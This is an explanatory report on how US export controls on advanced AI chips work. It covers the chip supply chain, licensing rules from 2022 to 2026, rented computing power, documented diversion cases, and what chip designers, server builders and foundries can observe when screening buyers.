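# Who can observe the end use of AI chips, and how export screening works

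## The path of an AI chip and what export rules forbid

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS justified the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by stating that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its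 citizens.

The companies that sell and ship the chips do most of the daily checking. Before a sale, they have to find out who is buying the chips, where they will go and what the buyer wants them for. This is called export screening, and it is unusually difficult for AI chips. Many companies handle a chip on its way to a data centre, and once it is there, its owner can sell its computing power over a network to people in another country without moving the chip.

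### From the designer to the rented server

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It sends each design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies, usually TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints many copies of the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and Nvidia buys the finished wafers. A packager then cuts each wafer into separate chips, joins them to fast memory, seals them and tests them. Foundries do some of this work themselves and specialist firms do the rest, normally for a fee and on chips the designer already owns.

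*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways data centre companies buy chips. Some buy directly from the designer. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which buy chips and mount them in complete machines. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers, and only a few large ones matter (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). They rarely deal with the final customer and instead sell to resellers, which are numerous, often small and spread around the world.

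Each of these sales transfers ownership. A chip that takes the longest channel belongs in turn to the designer, the server builder, the distributor, the reseller and the data centre operator. Freight forwarders (firms that arrange transport), carriers and warehouses hold the goods for days or weeks as they move between these companies, but never own them.

The operator is usually the chip's last owner, though someone else may own the building and lease out space, power and cooling. The operator rents computing time to customers, who can log in from any location and run their own programs. A customer may also pass this capacity on to customers of its own. The renting customer has neither bought nor received a chip.

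### Where, who holds, who uses, for what

Screening tries to establish where a chip is, who holds it, who uses its computing power, and for what purpose. Avellar and Grunewald group the available checks by end location, end user and end use, and they count as end users both companies that acquire chips and companies that only get access to them. The distinction between holder and user hardly matters for a bank that runs GPUs on its own premises, but in a rented data centre they are different companies, often in different countries.

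Suppose a Malaysian company buys a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, installs it in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and rents it to a software firm in Shenzhen, in southern China. An inspector can confirm the server's location by finding it, with the right serial numbers, in the building named on the shipping papers. Purchase records and the company register confirm that the Malaysian company owns it. But nothing in the rack shows who is logged in. To find that out, the inspector would need the operator's customer accounts, which would show the customer's name and bill but not whether the engineers in Shenzhen are training a translation model or running simulations for a weapons institute.

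The arrangement is not unusual. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of Johor's data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. That figure covers all data centre capacity, not just AI chips, but it gives an idea of how often the holder and the user there are different companies.

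The buyer's address also may not show where the chips go. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips that went to other countries and "did not even enter Singapore", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters in November 2026. US authorities are investigating allegations that Megaspeed routed chips to Chinese companies. Singapore is investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases. Its investigators questioned a former executive in 2025 but did not find enough evidence to charge her.

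### Export, re-export and transfer

American law distinguishes exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) describes a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. The bureau's regulation, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. The item doesn't have to move. If the Johor operator sells its server to the company across the corridor, that is a transfer, and so is a change in what a single company uses the server for. Below, "exporter" means anyone who does any of the three.

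A controlled American item also stays under the EAR no matter how many times it is resold, so a Thai reseller that has never dealt with an American company can break US law by shipping a server to China. The designer and the server builder are liable for what happens after a resale only if they knew, in the law's broad sense of the word, that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

Sending goods through another country does not remove the need for an export licence. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese company, a sale that required a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

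Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US law applies to them through foreign direct product rules. An item made abroad falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must be bound for a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Advanced foundries depend on American equipment and software, so the first condition is seldom in doubt, and disputes are about the second.

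### Which chips, which countries, which names

BIS gives each type of controlled item a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Without 4A090, an exporter could put a restricted chip in a server and ship the server as an ordinary computer. Some servers fall under other codes, for instance because they encrypt data. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS added paragraphs to nine of those codes so that equally powerful machines come under the same controls.

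What puts a chip into 3A090 is above all its total processing performance, or TPP. The basic step in running a neural network is the multiply-accumulate operation: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's peak rate for that step:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Multiplying by the bit length evens out the difference between number formats, since a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. A table of current chips published by the National Law Review (2026), a legal news site, lists the same figure for the H100 and 36,000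 for Nvidia's later B200.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values. It is about 127,000 for the eight H100s in the Johor server and 2,592,000 for a rack of 72 B200s.

Under the thresholds BIS adopted in October 2023, a chip falls into the most restricted part of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same total power from a larger number of small chips. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

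US export rules put countries under a US arms embargo in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, according to the National Law Review. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. They also apply to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of these places, wherever the company operates. This report calls such a firm a restricted-country company. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group is one, but a Singaporean-owned firm whose customers are all in Beijing is not. Much of the trouble with rented computing power stems from this difference.

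The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. In most cases an exporter needs a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is advanced. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates on the list. The sensors were a kind used in smartphones and cars, and Bosch had shipped them from outside the United States.

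### The rules since October 2022

| Rule | Who needs a licence for advanced AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters shipping to China | In force that month |
| October 2023 | Also exporters shipping to other D:5 countries and to a wider set that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, or to restricted-country companies anywhere | In force since 17 November 2023 |
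| January 2025 | Exporters shipping to any country, with exceptions | Never enforced |
| November 2026 | Also exporters shipping to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The October 2022 rule restricted chips by destination. BIS would refuse most applications to ship them to China, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy them. The October 2023 rule also considered where the buyer and its parent company were headquartered. It changed the technical thresholds as well, because Nvidia and others had designed chips to fall just below the old ones, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts.

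The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, went much further and required licences worldwide. Each customer could still buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies in Singapore, other than restricted-country companies, could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence.

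Some exporters seem to have thought the pause was broader than it was. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note on that guidance, concludes that a recipient's location in Singapore, the Emirates or Malaysia is not enough to determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

It is less clear whether the 2023 rule also covered rented computing power. The regulation's text, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad. That clearly covers a Chinese company's own data centre in Johor, but the text does not mention a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies that providing computing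 capacity fell outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered such rentals where a restricted-country company is the main user of the data centre. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive prohibition. The criticism has some force because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently believing it needed the power.

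The November 2026 rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted-country companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If an operator later starts renting them out in this way, that is an in-country transfer and needs authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not cover capacity in data centres inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

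BIS has also loosened some rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, and the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Reuters reports. An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer a sign of smuggling in itself, without knowing which model it is and whether a licence covers it. In July 2026 BIS also let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain approved companies there receive advanced chips without a licence.

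### How restricted companies got computing power anyway

Restricted-country companies have had three ways around the controls: diverted hardware, rented capacity, and chips of their own design made at foreign foundries.

Diversion is the most familiar violation. A company that is allowed to buy the chips does so, and then it or a later owner sends them to China. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, much of it servers with Nvidia chips. In a Texas case, investigators say a smuggling ring replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with those of an invented company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. The company's defenders make the weaker but more believable argument that it may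 have had no verified evidence and cannot follow every product after the sale.

Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad without smuggling chips. Once they could not buy the best chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly rose among the top importers of those chips, and data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. Everyone involved could describe the goods, the buyer and the destination truthfully on every form, so checks on documents and serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. Until November 2026, it was doubtful whether this arrangement broke the export rules.

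In the foundry route, a restricted-country company designs its own AI chip instead of acquiring Nvidia's, and has a foundry outside China make it, if necessary by ordering through another firm. BIS's 2022 rule already cited cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting China's military modernisation. The foundry has the design and can estimate how powerful the chip will be, but the order may be in another company's name. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which added screening procedures for foundries and packagers. The November 2026 rule goes further. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a foundry or packager now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless their designer has approved or authorised status.

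## What chip designers, server builders and resellers can see after a sale

Every company that sells an AI chip keeps records of the sale for purposes such as collecting payment and honouring the warranty. Export screening uses these records because they already exist. They are most detailed around the day of delivery and contain far more information about the seller's own buyer than about any later owner.

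### How Nvidia sells its chips

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, distinguishes direct from indirect customers. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself. They include server builders, distributors, firms that assemble complete systems, and some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia products through a direct customer. They include cloud companies, AI developers, ordinary businesses, public bodies and "neoclouds", which are young companies that build data centres mainly to rent out AI chips. A cloud company or AI developer can be both, since it may buy some chips from Nvidia and others inside a Dell server.

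Two direct customers accounted for 22 percent and 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia can follow buyers of that size closely. It has much less contact with the small resellers that the big distributors supply. Some of these resellers belong to its partner programme, which offers training and better terms, but a reseller that has never joined can still buy from one that has.

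Some of those outsiders make the final sale in China. C4ADS, in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), reviewed contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions and found at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. Regional Chinese resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals, and the chips were often buried in large orders for many manufacturers' goods. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but Nvidia's partner files would contain nothing about sellers of this kind.

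### What the designer records

Nvidia's records begin with the order. When chips are scarce, Nvidia also decides how many each buyer gets, and this allocation can involve companies that never deal with Nvidia directly. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that, in a smuggling case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a trading firm, Flying Tiger Tech, used a distributor, Albatron Technology, to order 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary, and falsely declared that it would use them itself. Flying Tiger was three sales away from Nvidia, yet a sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan allegedly pushed its quota through.

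An order gives some evidence of who will hold the chips and, if the buyer states a purpose, what they are for. The seller receives it before delivery, and nobody has to update it afterwards.

The delivery address can help show where a chip will be used, but for chips that go into another company's servers it is usually the address of a factory. Nvidia's sales figures don't show where chips end up either. Nvidia now reports revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers, so the $149.6 billion attributed to the United States, out of $216 billion for the year, is counted there regardless of where the chips went. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that Nvidia booked 22 percent of its chip sales to entities with operations in Singapore, but only 1 percent physically arrived there, according to *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom* (Kok and Latiff).

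Serial numbers last longer than any other record, and they connect a machine found years later to its first sale. A serial number alone doesn't show where the machine is or who owns it.

A chip designer can learn more from its partner-programme files than from orders, because cloud companies have to describe their business when they apply. When Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, it named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners", GZERO Media reports. Such a file can indicate who will use the computing power, which sales records rarely do, and Nvidia may have it before the servers arrive. The file goes out of date when the cloud company takes on new tenants.

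Once a chip is running, the designer's main contact with it is through software. Anyone can download Nvidia's basic driver for free. The download gives Nvidia the user's network address, which indicates a country unless the user routes the connection through another one. The address does not show which chips use the driver, since an engineer can download it once and copy it to a thousand servers. The engineer may also work for someone renting the servers rather than for their owner. Nvidia learns more from a paid licence, because the customer buys it for a set number of chips and must renew it. But customers can run the licence server on their own premises, and then Nvidia does not see which machines use the licence.

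Support requests can provide evidence about all four facts. An engineer reporting a fault may send error logs, the layout of the cluster and a description of the program that crashed. Nvidia refuses service and support for diverted systems, according to its statement in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). This policy makes diversion less attractive, but it also discourages owners of diverted servers from asking for help. If a customer never asks for support, the servers may be working well, the owner may be repairing them itself, or the servers may have been diverted to China.

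### Server builders, distributors and resellers

The server builder knows what the chip designer can't see, including which chips went into each server, who bought the server and where the builder shipped it. It also knows the configuration. A buyer that orders hundreds of servers with very fast links between them probably wants to train large models, while a buyer of a few standalone machines probably does not. Most owners also go to the builder first for repairs, so it receives warranty claims before Nvidia does. A claim includes a serial number, a contact and an address for the spare part or visiting engineer. This gives the builder newer evidence of the server's location, but only if something breaks while the server is under warranty.

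A server builder often knows only what the buyer has told it about the end user. The Wire China reports that in the Texas smuggling case, the buyer falsely told Lenovo that the servers were for an AI company in Thailand. The indictment of three people associated with Super Micro makes a similar allegation. Scannell (2026) writes in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that the defendants allegedly worked with executives at a Southeast Asian company to give the manufacturer false documents. Two of the defendants worked for the manufacturer, so people inside the company allegedly knew the documents were false.

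A distributor has less information about the machine and more about its sale. It records the reseller's orders, its credit and the warehouse or address where the goods were sent. Resellers often name their customer when they ask for a special price on a large deal, so the distributor may also learn who the next buyer is supposed to be. It is well placed to notice when several resellers ask for servers for the same customer. Once the goods leave the warehouse, it learns more about them only if they are returned.

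The reseller is closest to the final buyer. It negotiates with the buyer's staff, receives the payment and may install the servers, so it can know firsthand where they are and who holds them, and it often has a fair idea of their purpose. It knows this only for its own few customers. It also has the least to lose of any company in the chain, because a small reseller can close and reopen under another name.

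| Record | Who has it | Bears on | Arrives | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and allocations | Each seller, for its own buyer; the designer sometimes for later buyers | Holder, stated purpose | Before delivery | At delivery |
| Delivery addresses | Whoever ships the goods | Location | At shipment | At the first delivery |
| Serial numbers | Designer for chips, builder for servers | Location and holder, once matched with another record | At manufacture | Never, but useless until someone finds the machine |
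| Partner-programme files | Designer or builder | Holder, sometimes its tenants | On joining and at reviews | When the partner leaves |
| Warranty claims | Mostly the builder | Location, holder | When a part fails | At the end of the warranty |
| Support tickets | Builder or designer | Potentially all four facts | While the machine is running | When the contract ends or the owner stops calling |
| Software downloads | Designer | Rough location of the person downloading | At installation and updates | When the owner copies the software internally |
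| Software licences | Designer | Holder, number of chips | At activation and renewal | At expiry |

### Why visibility falls with each resale

A seller can make its buyer answer questions about end use as a condition of the sale, but it has no contract with anyone the buyer resells to. After one resale, the seller depends on what its customer passes on. After two, it also depends on what the second buyer told that customer. Daniel Gerkin, a trade lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*, says banned chips may have reached China because goods are hard to track from one vendor to the next.

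If investigators find a server with H100 chips in Shenzhen and want to know who diverted it, Nvidia can look up the chips' serial numbers and name the server builder. The builder can name the distributor, the distributor the reseller, and the reseller its buyer, which may be a shell company that no longer exists. The trace works only if all four companies, perhaps in four countries, answer truthfully, and one of them may have diverted the server. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that American officials could follow such a chain abroad without formal agreements with foreign governments, because the officials would need direct access to the companies' records.

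A builder also has no reason to look for a server until someone finds it. When The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers to Chinese companies through corporate filings, a spokesperson for Gigabyte, which had made some of them, asked the newspaper to share the records (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*).

Diverters can also falsify serial numbers. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell in 2024 to run spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia Looking Into How Its Chips Ended Up In China*, some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached the copies to other machines, and some smugglers changed the number stored in the operating system. A builder that receives a warranty claim for one of these numbers would conclude that the original server was still in place.

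Even respectable intermediaries can hide information. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list who signed an end-user agreement. In the Flying Tiger case, the order came through Albatron, a distributor listed on the Taiwan stock exchange. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the indictment, Super Micro therefore never examined where Flying Tiger's money came from.

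### What sellers gain by not asking

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left these checks to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. The Taiwanese indictment alleges that the Nvidia sales manager emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, although the site could not have run 130 such servers. It also alleges that a senior sales manager at Super Micro's subsidiary coached the buyer through the review, and that a colleague who found out where the servers were going took a share of the commissions. Days before the charges, Super Micro said it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation into smuggling.

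Nvidia had few people at its headquarters to catch chip smuggling. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Business Times. That share proves little, since most employees have nothing to do with sales. Relative to revenue, Nvidia has roughly one compliance employee for every $6 billion of annual sales.

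Sellers also had a lot of money at stake. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, says that the defendants broke its rules and evaded its controls. Nvidia has long argued that it does not gain from smuggling, and called grey-market resales "a burden on our business, not a benefit". This is true when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because a diverted chip then displaces a lawful sale. It is less true if the diverted chips go through customers that Nvidia would otherwise not have had. The company earned much of its revenue from two buyers, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* gives the fear of depending on a few customers as a reason Nvidia turned to new cloud companies in Asia.

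Resellers have legitimate reasons not to name their customers. A reseller's customer list is a large part of its value, and if it names a customer to its distributor, it risks losing that customer to the distributor or to a rival that buys from the same distributor. Nvidia also sells directly, so it is a potential competitor to every reseller below it. Competition law is another reason for caution, because a supplier that passes one dealer's prices and customers to another can inadvertently help them collude. Because honest dealers have these reasons to withhold the end customer's name, a smuggler can cite them too without arousing suspicion.

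An exporter can be liable if it knows that the buyer will divert the goods, and the law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The exporter must also inquire into any red flag, meaning a sign of possible diversion. A company that collects more information will find more red flags, and any it fails to resolve can later be used as evidence against it. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the law encourages companies to do only the minimum needed to avoid legal exposure, so American chip firms often don't know where their chips end up, although they are well placed to find out.

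BIS has tried to prevent this strategy by forbidding exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid relevant information. A builder that gets a repair request from Shenzhen for a server it sold to a customer in Bangkok may not delete the message and keep selling to that customer. The ban is harder to apply to information the builder never receives. BIS's guidance generally lets an exporter rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires more. A builder that offers no repairs outside the country of sale will never get the request from Shenzhen, and it can give ordinary commercial reasons for that policy. To prove self-blinding, BIS would have to show that the builder adopted the policy to avoid knowing.

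Enforcement has done little to change companies' incentives. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to investigate strong signs of diversion and violations follow.

### What Nvidia could have known

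Former officials who think Nvidia should have noticed the diversion point to the volume of chips going to Southeast Asia. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore ranked third in the world in AI chip imports relative to GDP, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, said he never got "a straight answer" on how so many chips could go to the region without serving customers in China.

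The volumes are good evidence of Chinese demand but weaker evidence of smuggling. Chips that stayed in Johor and were rented to customers in Shenzhen would have raised Malaysia's imports just as much as chips that passed through on their way to China, and such rentals were not clearly illegal at the time. Regional totals also don't show which customer is smuggling. But only Nvidia could add up those totals, because Super Micro and Dell each saw only their own sales to Thailand, while Nvidia supplied the chips for both. A smuggler who spread orders across several builders could look ordinary to each of them, and according to press interviews cited by Grunewald and Fist, most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed worked with several distributors.

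Estimates of how many chips have been diverted vary widely. Extrapolating from known cases, Grunewald and Fist put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI, a research group, adds up allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Neither figure comes from sellers' records, so neither can show how much of the diversion Nvidia could see at the time.

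Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and they allegedly went on to China. According to Engadget's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre capacity needed to run them. A rough calculation supports that figure. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case were worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,600 servers, which at around 14 kilowatts each would need 65 megawatts before cooling. Older servers at half the price and 10 kilowatts each would need more than 90 megawatts. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, so a new one of this size would have been newsworthy.

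Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Its spokesperson argued that a young company can borrow against its servers, including to pay for data centre space. On this view, a buyer may reasonably own servers before it has anywhere to put them. That isn't absurd, since 100 megawatts would be a small part of the 3,400 megawatts that Kok and Latiff give as the total for Thai data centres of all kinds as of February 2026.

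The reply fits badly with what Nvidia had said about its own checks. In spring 2025 four of its executives briefed Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Allen, who took notes, they said that Nvidia prevented smuggling by checking whether customers had the power to run the chips, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. Either Nvidia checked OBON's power supply and had the fact that the officials say it missed, or the check it described to Allen had a large gap. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, defended Nvidia on different grounds, telling The New York Times that it was growing very fast in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should have said exactly what they wanted.

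In 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called large-scale smuggling implausible because the servers weigh up to two tonnes and a smuggler would lose access to parts and repairs. He had changed his position by 3 December 2026, when he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (AFP, in The Standard) with "sources of leakages" along the way (ABP Live, *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*). He said the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

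He also pointed out that data centres often leave servers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*. This helps Nvidia's case, because a warehouse full of unopened servers would not by itself prove smuggling.

Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had never knowingly diverted its technology, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In a slightly different written statement two days earlier, he said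 Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that it believed would divert them to China. An exporter can be liable if it is aware of a high probability of diversion, even if it does not believe diversion will happen.

The argument from complexity is strong for small resellers outside Nvidia's programmes but weaker for large orders of the newest servers. Flying Tiger was a customer's customer's customer, yet Nvidia staff in Taiwan allegedly handled its quota by name. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Loizos writes in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia* that in November 2026 Nvidia told Dell and Super Micro to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it assessed whether its partners there were meeting American requirements. Nvidia could therefore still influence where the builders sent servers containing chips it had already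 sold.

That influence has limits, or Nvidia did not always use it. Shipping records show more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware going to a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal block list, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said the block remains in place, but the company has not explained the shipments. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to use software that locates their servers.

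## How foundries and packagers screen the companies whose chips they make

A foundry's customers range from Nvidia to little-known start-ups, and a small designer may be ordering for a restricted company. The foundry and the packager that finishes the chip therefore have to screen the designer.

### What the factory can see

To order a chip, a designer sends the foundry a layout file that describes the shapes on every layer of the silicon. The foundry knows the area of each die, the piece of silicon that becomes a chip or part of one. It also knows the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology it uses to make the chip. The node determines how many transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into a square millimetre, so the foundry can estimate how many a die contains from the node and the die's area.

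A chip's performance is harder for the foundry to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its January 2025 rule that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the layout file, and that working out performance from the file is difficult anyway. The designer's datasheet states the chip's TPP, but a designer that wants to evade the controls can understate it.

The packager can see how many dies share a package and whether they sit next to high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that chips for training large AI models need. A foundry that ships bare wafers to another company for packaging may learn neither fact. BIS worried that a customer could order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then pay a separate packager to build it into a product above the control threshold.

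| Fact | Foundry | Packager |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | Knows it | Learns it from the foundry or designer |
| Die area | Knows it | Can measure it |
| Transistor count | Can estimate it | Can estimate it once it knows the node |
| Dies per package, attached memory | Only if it also does the packaging | Knows both |
| TPP | Designer's datasheet | Designer's datasheet |
| Customer's name | Knows it | Knows it |
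| Final buyer and use | What the designer says | What the designer says, plus a delivery address |

### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a central part of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to BIS that the Chinese design company Sophgo had ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The letter cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and says that Huawei obtained millions of dies.

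Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had never had any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect.

In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty, according to the committee's letter, and has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

If the committee's account is right, TSMC knew its customer's real name, the node and the die size, but not that the die would go into a Huawei processor. The public evidence that it did came from someone opening the finished product.

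In its October 2023 guidance, BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control threshold. For those chips, foundries had to rely mostly on what the designer told them.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

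Since the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager exporting a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or a more advanced one must presume that the chip falls into the most restricted part of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. The presumption therefore covers many ordinary phone and car chips. It applies only to foundries and packagers, so a distributor that later resells a phone chip can classify it in the usual way.

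A foundry can rebut the presumption with a datasheet, but only if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". Approved designers have been through a government review. BIS initially listed 33, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. To join them, a company must disclose its ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, describe the advanced chips it plans to design, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies from restricted countries cannot apply.

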